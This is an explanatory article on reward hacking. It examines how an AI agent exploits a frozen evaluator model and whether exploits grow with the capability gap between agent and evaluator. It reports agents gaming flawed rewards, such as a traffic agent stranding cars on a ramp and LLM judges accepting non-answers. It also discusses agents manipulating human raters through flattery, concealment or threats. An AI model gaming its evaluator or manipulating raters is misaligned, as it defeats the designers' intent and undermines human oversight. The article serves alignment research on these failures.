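# The capability gap between an optimizing agent and the human model that scores it

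## Why an agent is scored by a model of a human

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the *agent*, by scoring what it does. The agent produces an output or takes an action, a scoring procedure returns a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the agent's learned behaviour its *policy*, and often use that word for the agent itself. Training strengthens whatever the scoring procedure rewards, whether or not the designers would have approved of it.

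A programmer can write the scoring procedure for a board game in a few lines, but nobody can do that for most of the work people want from AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can turn off its camera, and if it is rewarded for cleaning up, it can make messes to clean. The obvious remedy is to have a person rate what the agent did instead of using a formula.

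A live rater is slow and expensive, since training can require far more scores than any person has time to give. The more serious problem is that the rater is also part of the world the agent acts on.

### From a live rater to a fixed model

An agent whose score depends on what a person says can raise that score by changing what the person says, including through flattery, concealment or threats. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a form of reward hacking, their term for strategies that formally maximize the reward while defeating the designer's intent. They reason that something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent with a wide enough reach can interfere with it. If a human is part of the computation, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm the human. Constant supervision helps only in part. A user who rates the agent throughout training can penalize a bad strategy as soon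 as it appears, but the agent may also learn to influence the ratings or keep the user from giving them.

One solution is to collect the human judgments first and train a model to predict them. The agent then learns from the model's score. An *evaluator model* is a model, usually of a human's judgment, whose score the agent's training or selection aims to raise. It is a *frozen evaluator* if nobody updates it while the agent optimizes against it. Amodei and colleagues suggest this arrangement as one defence, called "reward pretraining", in which supervised learning produces a fixed reward function ahead of time, separately from any interaction with the environment. DeepMind (2019) described a similar working method, ReQueST. It starts from a generative model of initial states and a model of how the environment changes, both trained on existing data such as random trajectories or safe demonstrations.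 It uses these models to synthesize hypothetical behaviours, chosen to be as informative as possible, which a user labels with rewards. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and an agent then trains on the network's predictions.

Freezing the evaluator removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the raters, because they gave their ratings before the agent began to learn, and the evaluator's parameters stay the same whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent therefore can't raise its score by influencing a rater. It might still break into the computer that runs the evaluator, but that is a computer security problem.

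Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a looser arrangement in his essay *human in the counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that has a small chance of landing heads, say 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the system consults a human. Either way, it acts on a prediction of what the human would say if the coin landed heads. A system that makes a million decisions would consult the human about ten times. These consultations keep the human in practice and give the predictor fresh data, so this evaluator is not frozen. Christiano adds that a predictor able to handle more extreme hypotheticals might not need a human at all, because it could predict what a person would have said after training for the role.

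### Prediction error and human error

When a learned predictor replaces the person who scores the agent, it gives some outputs higher scores than they deserve. Christiano observes that, with a strong predictor, one can trace any failure of the system either to the predictor or to a mistake that a real human overseer would also have made.

Suppose an agent drafts plans for repairing a pier, and an evaluator model predicts the score out of ten that a certain engineer would give each plan. One plan omits the load calculations but copies the layout of plans the engineer has praised before. The model wrongly predicts a 9. The engineer would notice the omission and give the plan a 3, which is what it is worth. Another plan is complete and well argued, but it calls for bolts made of an alloy that corrodes in seawater, a fact the engineer never learned. The model correctly predicts that the engineer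 would give this plan a 9, but the engineer would be mistaken, because the plan is worth a 2.

Write E for the evaluator's score, H for the mark the human would have given and W for the plan's true worth. The total error then splits into two parts:

E − W = (E − H) + (H − W)

The sum is 6 + 0 for the plan without load calculations and 0 + 7 for the plan with the wrong bolts. More ratings and a better network shrink the prediction error, E − H, but not the human error, H − W, which a perfect copy of the engineer would reproduce in full. Christiano's proposal can reduce human error caused by haste or emotional pressure, because the predictor can estimate what the person would say after long, calm thought, which a live rater has no time for. It helps with the bolts only if the engineer would have found the missing fact by thinking longer.

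An agent's *world model* is its internal means of predicting the effects of its actions. In the case of the bolts, if the agent's world model covers corrosion and the evaluator has no information about it, only the agent can distinguish sound plans from plans that merely pass. Such knowledge makes exploitation easier but isn't required. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimizer need not represent the evaluator's weakness, since keeping whatever scores well can be enough to concentrate the agent's behaviour on that weakness.

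If a person can be persuaded to give a wrong score, an accurate model of that person will give the same wrong score. An argument that would have persuaded the engineer to give a 9 also gets a 9 from the model, even though no real person has been influenced. The objection from the capability gap is about such scoring errors, whether they come from the prediction or from the human being predicted, so it applies even when there is nobody to manipulate.

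### Overrating and what optimization does with it

*Overrating* is the evaluator's score for an output minus that output's true worth, on a common scale:

g = (evaluator's score) − (true worth)

Three invented repair plans show how it can decide which plan wins.

| Plan | Evaluator's score | True worth | Overrating g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 9 | 2 | +7 |

The evaluator overrates C so much that it ranks C first, although C is the worst of the three. An *exploit* is an output or strategy that gets its score from being overrated rather than from its true worth.

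The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is *best-of-N*, which involves no training. It draws N outputs from the agent and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. If the first two draws are plans A and B, best-of-2 keeps B, which scores 7 and is worth 6. If the third draw is plan C, best-of-3 keeps C, which scores 9 but is worth only 2. To detect this fall in worth, an experimenter needs a *gold standard*, an independent measure of true worth that is not used in training. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which further optimization raises the evaluator's score while the gold standard falls.

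Wahi notes that an evaluator that adds the same constant to every output's true worth still ranks the outputs correctly. If it added 3 to the true worth of each plan, the scores would be 10, 9 and 5, and A would win. Overrating does harm when it varies between outputs and is high among those that optimization favours. Even then, the most overrated output does not always win. A plan D with a true worth of 0 and a score of 8 would have the largest g but would still lose to C.

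An exploit can also raise the score without changing true quality. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process rewrote a language model's instructions. One rewrite raised the share of outputs that passed a check on their stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the scoring model rated highly. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at that did not change. This single incident doesn't show how common the problem is, but it shows why a rising score is suspicious if the gold standard doesn't rise with it.

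Even a designer who carefully chooses a better proxy (a substitute for true worth) can hardly avoid leaving some opening for exploits. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies (every rule for choosing actions, including rules with an element of chance), a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward carries no information. The result does not establish how large the loss would be or how able an agent must be to cause it.

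### Early statements of the worry

Christiano raised the problem in 2014 when he proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. He expected the design to fail mildly because the agent acts only on what looks good both to itself and to the overseer, so an apathetic overseer would produce a listless agent, not a hostile one. But he also saw that an overseer might rate some actions highly out of misunderstanding, and that an agent maximizing approval might find and take them.

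Christiano's answer was to keep the overseer ahead of the agent. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an article on a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, starts from the premise that approval-directed behaviour works best when the overseer is very smart, and describes how to build up to such an overseer. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. In practice, the human rates a proposed action with the agent's help, and a model trained on occasional human ratings of this kind supplies the rest. Christiano later wrote that the main hope of withstanding an agent's attacks was an overseer that was smarter than the agent and had some access to its reasoning. The overseer needs this advantage because an attacker has to find only one unguarded weak point.

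An evaluator that is a frozen model of an ordinary human is not guaranteed to stay more capable than the agent. Christiano saw an advantage in predicted oversight because the predictor never has to exceed human ability, which makes the scheme feasible early. But this also limits the evaluator to human-level judgment. Once the agent is more capable than the human, even a perfect prediction of the human's judgment only reproduces the judgment of someone less capable than the agent.

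In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that the learning system is usually "a potentially powerful agent while the reward function is a static object" that cannot respond to attempts to game it. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations the learning system rates highly but a human would rate low. This checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. They also expected a workable hack to be more likely to exist when the agent and its available strategies are more complex. Reward pretraining, they noted, may open other vulnerabilities, because a reward function that stops learning cannot correct itself.

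*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward, from reward gaming, which exploits places where the reward function mistakenly gives undesired behaviour a high reward. Freezing the evaluator prevents tampering through the human rater but doesn't prevent gaming, which the paper considers solvable in principle by improving the reward model. The paper also notes that an agent is more constrained than someone attacking an image classifier, who can often feed it any picture, because the agent has to bring about the misleading observations in its environment. This constraint is weaker for a language model, whose text goes directly to the evaluator.

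None of these sources defines a unit for "smarter" or "more powerful". The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the agent and the evaluator model, and a figure for it means little unless the measure is stated. The measure may be size in parameters, an Elo rating (a number computed from the results of head-to-head contests) or skill at a particular task. The gap is also distinct from the amount of optimization. Even a weak agent will find outputs that the evaluator misjudges if it searches long enough, so the claim that exploits grow with the gap needs a separate argument.

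### Reward models and LLM judges as stand-ins

Experimenters have no faithful model of a person's considered judgment on which to test that claim, so they use two substitutes. A learned reward model is a network trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict which outputs people will prefer. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to score outputs, often against a written list of criteria. Both are inexpensive to run, easy to freeze, and available in many sizes, so an experimenter can change the evaluator while holding the agent fixed.

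When an evaluator only accepts or rejects outputs, its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A judge that passes 30 of 200 wrong answers has a rate of 15%. To measure how much a method helps, experimenters often report the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that the method closes. If the baseline is 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 80% and the method reaches 75%, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. The figure depends on both the baseline and the ceiling, so a low ceiling can make a modest method look strong.

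The substitutes do show the basic failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique in which a reward model supplies the score. These language models frequently produced text that the reward model scored very highly but human raters scored badly. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) find that optimizing benchmark scores and optimizing learned rewards are similar enough in structure to treat as related cases of a proxy diverging from its target. They caution that the similarity does not establish a common cause.

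A reward model is trained on human raters' labels, so it can learn the raters' mistakes. A prompted LLM judge does not predict any particular person's ratings, so there is no H in the equation above, and prediction error cannot be separated from human error. Experiments with such judges can show how large E − W becomes, but not how much of it would also occur with a good model of a real person.

Stand-ins also tend to resemble the agent more closely than a human does. The agent and the judge are often both language models with similar architectures and overlapping training data, and sometimes they are the same model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than human work would be. The warning is about AI systems that do safety research, so applying it to evaluators is an inference.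 If it does apply, a judge will tend to miss the mistakes that the agent tends to make. Ulurmak and Kurban list studies of judges' preference for their own outputs among their evidence. Experiments with LLM judges would then overstate how easy a human evaluator is to exploit. The bias could also run the other way, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also expects AI systems to make errors unlike human mistakes, and a human reviewer may be worse than a related model at recognizing those. The resemblance would matter less if the eventual human model were a language model fine-tuned on one person's judgments, because it would also share much of the agent's architecture and training data.

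## The argument that a stronger agent exploits a weaker evaluator

The claim that exploits grow with the capability gap rests on four premises:

1. The evaluator overrates some outputs.
2. Training or selection favours whatever the evaluator scores highly.
3. A more capable agent can produce more of the outputs that the evaluator overrates, including some that it overrates by a wider margin.
4. A less capable evaluator cannot notice that these outputs are worse than they look.

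If all four hold, the part of the agent's score that comes from overrating grows as the agent becomes more capable relative to the evaluator. In the pier example, a mediocre agent can copy the layout of plans the engineer liked. A better agent can also write a false load calculation that only a specialist in marine structures would question, and a model of a general engineer will accept it.

The first two premises don't mention anyone's ability. They are enough to produce overrating by themselves, and a small statistical model shows how much.

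### Selection without a capability gap

Suppose the true worth W of an agent's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator gives each output a score E = W + g, where g is the amount by which it overrates the output. Suppose g is independent of W and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², so s is the typical size of the evaluator's error relative to the spread in true worth. Best-of-N selects the output with the highest E from N outputs.

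The scores have variance 1 + s². If m is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the winning score averages m√(1 + s²). True worth contributes 1 to the variance of the scores and error contributes s², and with normal distributions a high score divides in the same proportion. On average a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of it is true worth and the rest is error. Multiplying through gives:

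expected true worth = m/√(1 + s²)

expected overrating = s²m/√(1 + s²)

| N | m | Worth and overrating, s = 0.5 | Worth and overrating, s = 1 | Worth and overrating, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 and 0.34 | 1.09 and 1.09 | 0.69 and 2.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 and 0.56 | 1.77 and 1.77 | 1.12 and 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 and 0.72 | 2.29 and 2.29 | 1.45 and 5.80 |

Overrating grows with N whatever the value of s, but so does true worth. With s = 1, going from 10 draws to 1,000 more than doubles both. The exploit can therefore grow, widening the gap between the winner's score and its worth, while the outcome improves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In the benign case, the correlation between score and true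 worth among the very highest scorers tends to zero, so the score becomes uninformative, but true worth keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already shown that this correlation fades extremely slowly when errors are independent and normal.

The formulas also use separate terms for how hard the agent searches (N) and how badly the evaluator errs (s), but they have no term for the difference in ability between agent and evaluator. The evaluator would overrate a strong agent and a weak one equally if both had the same N, s and spread of outputs. The gap therefore matters only if the agent's ability changes one of these quantities or the shape of the error.

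### An evaluator that discounts its own scores

Decision analysts call the selection effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

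Their remedy, Bayesian adjustment, is the best reply to premise 1. The evaluator combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme values towards the average. In the selection model this means multiplying every score by 1/(1 + s²). With s = 1 and N = 1,000, the winner's raw score averages 4.58 and its adjusted score averages 2.29, which equals its expected true worth. The adjustment reduces average overrating to zero for any N. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of their environment, therefore says that this form of Goodhart's law appears to be the easiest to beat.

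But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the agent keeps the same output. The adjustment makes the scores accurate on average, but it improves the choice only when the evaluator knows which kinds of output it scores less reliably and discounts those scores more heavily. The adjustment also requires accurate estimates of how much worth and scoring error vary among this particular agent's outputs, and a frozen evaluator has to rely on estimates from before the agent's training. Premise 1 still holds in a narrower form: the evaluator overrates some outputs relative to others, and it can't tell which ones from its own estimate of its reliability.

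### When further selection lowers true worth

The benign result depends on the mild assumption that the evaluator's errors are normal and independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator is exactly right except about one output in a thousand, chosen at random, which it overrates by 20 points. The winner's expected true worth is 1.52 at N = 10 and 2.27 at N = 100, but only 1.37 at N = 1,000. Ten draws rarely include an overrated output. A thousand draws have a 63% chance of including at least one, in which case an overrated output wins regardless of its true worth.

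A heavy-tailed error has this effect at every scale. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, so a longer search keeps finding errors far larger than earlier ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an evaluator whose error is independent of true worth and an agent that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true worth is sufficiently lighter, the expected true worth of the accepted outputs approaches that of an unselected output as the threshold rises without limit, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. If the tail of the error is light enough and true worth has no upper bound, expected true worth instead rises without limit.

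El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate how selective one can safely be when scores have thick-tailed error. If scores and true worth have a correlation of 0.9 across all outputs, keeping fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token strings and 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search algorithm built to find high-scoring strings gained little. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed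 too. The chat texts also all came from one small model. A more capable agent would write different texts, and the evaluator's errors on those could have a heavier tail.

Yet reward models are overoptimized in experiments, which would not happen if their error were light-tailed and independent of true worth. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true worth. In their example, true worth is normal with variance 1, and the evaluator is exact except on middling outputs, those worth between −1 and 1. Its error on these outputs has a standard deviation of 2 but averages zero at each level of worth. These numbers imply that outputs scoring above 1 have an average true worth of about 0.74, while those scoring above 3 average only about 0.34. Outputs worth more than 3 are so rare that most scores above 3 come from middling outputs with large positive errors.

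Error can also be negatively correlated with true worth. Suppose both are normal, with variance 1 for true worth, variance s² for error, and covariance c. Each extra point of score then adds an average of (1 + c)/(1 + s² + 2c) points of true worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this gain stays positive as long as true worth varies more than error does. When error varies more, the gain can be negative. With s² = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true worth by an average of a quarter of a point. This could happen if effort spent impressing the evaluator reduces the effort spent on the work.

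### Outputs outside the evaluator's experience

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy diverges from a goal. The normal selection model is an instance of the regressional variant, in which selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its noise. They regard this variant as unavoidable. The extremal variant occurs when selection moves into a region where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. They compare it to an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

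An evaluator model can fail in the same way on outputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose it learned from repair plans with a level of technical detail between 0 and 5, where each unit of detail added one point to a plan's worth. Above 5, the evaluator still adds a point per unit, but each further unit obscures the plan and lowers its worth by a point. A plan at level 8 then scores 8 but is worth 2. If an agent can reach level c, above 5, and adds as much detail as it can, the evaluator overrates its plan by 2(c − 5).

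This formula contains a gap between what the agent can produce and what the evaluator has learned to judge. The gap does harm in this example because extra detail starts to reduce the output's worth exactly where the evaluator's experience ends. If more detail kept helping, the evaluator would extrapolate correctly and the gap would do no harm.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of policies trained against learned reward models, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals works against the measure. The paper argues that its results are unlikely to include adversarial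 effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warns that its scaling laws may fail once models become strong enough.

The agent's ability matters differently in each of these mechanisms. Regressional error can arise from repeated draws alone. An extremal failure requires an agent that can produce unusual outputs, though it may do so by accident. A deliberate adversarial strategy requires a model of the evaluator good enough to predict its mistakes, so a large advantage in ability should help most with this mechanism.

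### Limiting the selection

Designers can undermine premise 2 by limiting how far selection goes. In training they commonly penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. Wahi shows that if the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average overrating of a policy at divergence d from the starting policy differs from the starting policy's by at most M√(d/2).

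For best-of-N, d is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. If errors span 10 points, best-of-2 can therefore add at most 3.1 points of average overrating, and best-of-10 at most 8.4. At N = 100 the formula gives more than 10 points, so it adds no limit beyond the one the range already sets. The guarantee is useful only for light selection, but there it holds however capable the agent is and however poor the evaluator is. It doesn't limit the overrating present before optimization, which may be greater for a more capable agent.

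The guarantee also depends on errors having a limited range. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being worth no more than the starting policy. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely produces an output with an enormous error. A light-tailed or bounded reward prevents this. Building an agent that doesn't aim at the evaluator's score also weakens premise 2. This is the idea behind having the agent judge plans with its own world model.

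### What a more capable agent can reach

Premise 3 is partly true by definition. Wahi proves that if one set of possible policies contains another, the worst overrating in the larger set is at least as great as in the smaller. An agent that can do everything a weaker agent can, and more, has at least as many exploits available. But it may not find them, and a narrow search can find an exploit that a broad search misses.

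A policy that has moved farther from its starting point is not necessarily more overrated. In Wahi's counterexample, there are three outputs, all worth 0, but the evaluator gives the second a score of 1. The starting policy chooses each output a third of the time, so its average overrating is 0.33. A new policy that moves a long way, choosing the first output 70% of the time, lowers the average overrating to 0.15. Another that barely moves, choosing the second output 40% of the time, raises it to 0.4.

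In a five-output calculation by Wahi, the effect of best-of-N also depends on which outputs the evaluator overrates. With an evaluator that overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-N first raises expected true worth from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A second evaluator overrates the agent's most common output, which is worthless, so expected true worth falls from the start and the agent needs no special ability to find the exploit.

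The larger difficulty for premise 3 is that a more capable agent can also earn its score honestly. The selection model can represent this by giving the agent's outputs an average worth μ and a standard deviation σ, in place of 0 and 1:

expected true worth = μ + σ²m/√(σ² + s²)

expected overrating = s²m/√(σ² + s²)

In this model, raising μ increases true worth and leaves overrating unchanged. Raising σ makes the agent more capable, in that its best work stands further above its average, and reduces overrating. With s = 1, N = 1,000 and μ = 0, doubling σ from 1 to 2 lowers expected overrating from 2.29 to 1.45 and raises expected true worth from 2.29 to 5.80.

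The optimizer's curse weakens for the same reason when the options' true values are far apart, since estimation errors are then less likely to change which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error that had understated the expected disappointment in their simulation of three options. The corrected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they lie one unit apart and 0.07 when they lie three units apart. The probability of choosing the best option rises from 0.33 to 0.73 and then to 0.98.

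The ability to solve tasks properly reduces an agent's incentive to exploit the evaluator even more when the score has a ceiling. If the evaluator only accepts or rejects, an agent that can properly solve 99% of its tasks can benefit from exploits on at most the remaining 1%. With an open-ended score, an exploit can still add points to work that is already good.

Overrating grows with ability only if the evaluator's errors also grow enough to outweigh this effect. If s rises from 1 to 3 while σ rises from 1 to 2, again with N = 1,000 and μ = 0, expected overrating rises from 2.29 to 8.09, though true worth also improves, from 2.29 to 3.60. The argument therefore needs Premise 4 to give a reason for s to rise.

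### Whether a weaker evaluator can notice

Noticing a fault often takes much less ability than producing the work, so an evaluator weaker than the agent will not necessarily miss the agent's subtler faults. A reader who could never design a pier can see that a beam is two metres shorter in the drawing than in the calculation. Total ability, whether measured by parameter count or Elo rating, is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent can exploit the evaluator. That depends on the evaluator's skill at spotting the particular faults that raise the score, which outside help from critics or proofs can extend.

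Wang and Huang (2026) formalize the premise in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They describe an output's quality by N separate dimensions (N no longer stands for a number of draws), of which the evaluator covers only K, where K < N. The agent divides a budget of effort, B, among the dimensions, and B measures its capability. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluator's weights, rather than the designer's real objective, drive the agent's behaviour. They prove that the agent's division of effort is always worse than the best possible one, and that the agent tends to neglect the dimensions the evaluator doesn't cover.

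Suppose a plan has two dimensions, clarity and soundness, which matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluator sees only clarity, and λ is one half. An even split of effort would be best, but the agent puts 80% into clarity. With 100 units of effort, the plan is worth 13.4 instead of the possible 14.1. With 10,000 units, it is worth 134 instead of 141. The loss grows tenfold, but so does the plan's worth, so a more capable agent is still better as long as coverage stays fixed.

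Wang and Huang therefore assume that the effective coverage of the evaluation does not rise as B rises, an assumption they call C1. They then let the agent use part of its budget to produce outputs that are harder to assess. From this they conjecture that the agent benefits from doing so once its capability passes some threshold, and that beyond this threshold there may be a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent yields a worse outcome. They present both claims as conjectures because C1 is, in their words, "plausible but not undeniable" and because they have not verified a condition that a full proof would need.

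They support C1 with an argument from information theory. They argue that more capable agents produce longer chains of tool use and more intricate reasoning, and that an evaluation signal of fixed size loses fidelity as what it describes becomes more complex. They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. The theorem limits how much information a score can contain about an output, but it doesn't imply that the score contains less when the agent is more capable. Capable agents can also write shorter and clearer outputs, or set out their reasoning so that faults are easier to see.

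A signal with few dimensions can still be accurate. Wahi notes that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering that a task requires. Wang and Huang's measure of true worth is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluator that reported exactly that sum would distort nothing, even though Wang and Huang would count its signal as having one dimension. Exploits come from qualities that the score omits or misweighs, and the number of dimensions in the score doesn't determine how many such qualities there are.

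C1 is also weaker than the premise it is meant to express, because it allows coverage to stay constant. In that case, the budget example above still applies and more capability still helps. Wang and Huang attribute the loss of fidelity to the capability gap, but C1 refers only to the agent's budget and has no variable for the evaluator's ability. To make exploits depend on the gap, C1 would also have to state that a more able evaluator covers more of what the same agent produces.

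They have better support for a related claim about tools. Each new tool can interact with every existing one, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. Suppose each tool has one quality to check, one pair of tools in five interacts and adds another, and the evaluator checks only one quality per tool. With 10 tools it covers 10 of 19 qualities, or 53%, and with 100 tools it covers 100 of 1,090, or 9%.

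This is a concrete mechanism by which evaluation could fall behind. But it concerns the share of qualities covered, and the number of tools is at best a loose measure of capability. The count also gives every interaction equal weight. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a covered quality can improve an uncovered one that is correlated with it.

They propose giving the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluator ignores, but they report no such experiment. Testing premise 4 would also require keeping the agent the same and having evaluators of different ability score its outputs.

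## Experiments that vary the agent and the evaluator separately

Replacing the evaluator changes both its quality and the capability gap, so an experiment that varies only the evaluator can't show which of them matters. Suppose an experimenter trains the same agent against two evaluators, and the weaker one accepts more wrong answers. This result is consistent with the claim that exploits grow with the capability gap, because the weaker evaluator is further behind the agent. It is equally consistent with the simpler claim that a poor evaluator makes more mistakes, whatever agent it scores.

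Replacing the agent has a similar drawback. If exploits become more common with a stronger agent, the cause could be the gap or the agent's own ability, since an agent that can produce a wider range of outputs may do better against any evaluator. A null result is more informative, because if the gap widens and exploits do not increase, the wider gap made no difference, at least for that evaluator and over that range.

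A crossed design trains each of several agents against each of several evaluators, so that some pairs have the same capability gap but different evaluators. For example, if two agents score 1 and 2 on a single ability scale and two evaluators score 3 and 4, the gap is 2 both for the weaker agent with the weaker evaluator and for the stronger agent with the stronger evaluator.

| | Evaluator at 3 | Evaluator at 4 |
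|---|---|---|
| Agent at 1 | Evaluator leads by 2 | Evaluator leads by 3 |
| Agent at 2 | Evaluator leads by 1 | Evaluator leads by 2 |

If only the gap matters, exploits are equally common when the weaker agent faces the weaker evaluator (top left) and when the stronger agent faces the stronger evaluator (bottom right). If only the evaluator's quality matters, exploits are more common in the top-left combination, and changing the agent within a column makes no difference. Both could matter to some degree. If exploitation increases with aA − bV, where A is the agent's ability and V is the evaluator's, then a equals b when only the gap matters, and a is zero when only the evaluator's quality matters.

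### Measures of the gap

The table assumes that one scale fits both agent and evaluator, but real experiments have no such scale. The simplest substitute is the ratio of their parameter counts, which is easy to look up but ignores differences in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave LLM judges 14 strings that contain no answer and counted how often the judges marked them correct. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge with 35 billion parameters, accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller, later model from the same family, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of the problems.

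Skill at the task is closer to what the argument is about, but the agent and the evaluator have different tasks. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compares the agent's accuracy at solving problems with the judge's AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wang puts both on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts:

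judge's lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(agent's accuracy)

For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and an agent that solves 33% of the problems, the judge's lead over the agent is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. Wang calls this lead the capability gap. A larger gap means the judge is further ahead, so the gap account predicts fewer exploits.

Parameter count and skill can rank the same pairs of policy and judge differently. Wang trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. The OLMo-2 judge has 14.9 times as many parameters as the policy, and the Qwen judge has 6.3 times as many. But the OLMo-2 judge has a lower AUC, so its lead over the policy in skill is about 2.29, slightly less than the Qwen judge's 2.40.

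A judge and an agent can have a lead of zero without being equally able. An agent that solves 61% of its problems and a judge with an AUC of 0.61 would have a lead of zero, although the judge is not much better than chance. The lead can be used to rank combinations by how far ahead the judge is, but not to find the point where the agent overtakes the judge. Elo ratings from contests between overseers and agents avoid this problem, but they require a game that both sides can play.

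### Stronger agents under a fixed rule

The early evidence that more capable agents exploit their rewards more comes from experiments without a learned evaluator. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed reward formulas for four simulated tasks: traffic control, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each formula and measured the true reward separately. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these it fell abruptly.

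In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the formula rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merge their car into the traffic, which slows the other cars a little. Above a certain network size, agents stop their car on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rises because most cars are on the motorway and no longer slow down for merging cars, but the passengers on the ramp are stuck. Tests on small networks alone would not have revealed this behavior.

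Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. In another version of the traffic task, agents that could control acceleration more precisely earned about the same score but a lower true reward. In the Atari game, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues also tried to catch harmful policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector they reported in detail performed poorly on at least one of the five tasks they tested it on.

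These results support premise 3, that a more capable agent can reach more of what the evaluator overrates. They can't isolate the effect of the capability gap, because the evaluator was a formula, which has no ability to compare with the agent's. Greater capability also didn't always lower the true reward. In one Atari game, the formula rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints.

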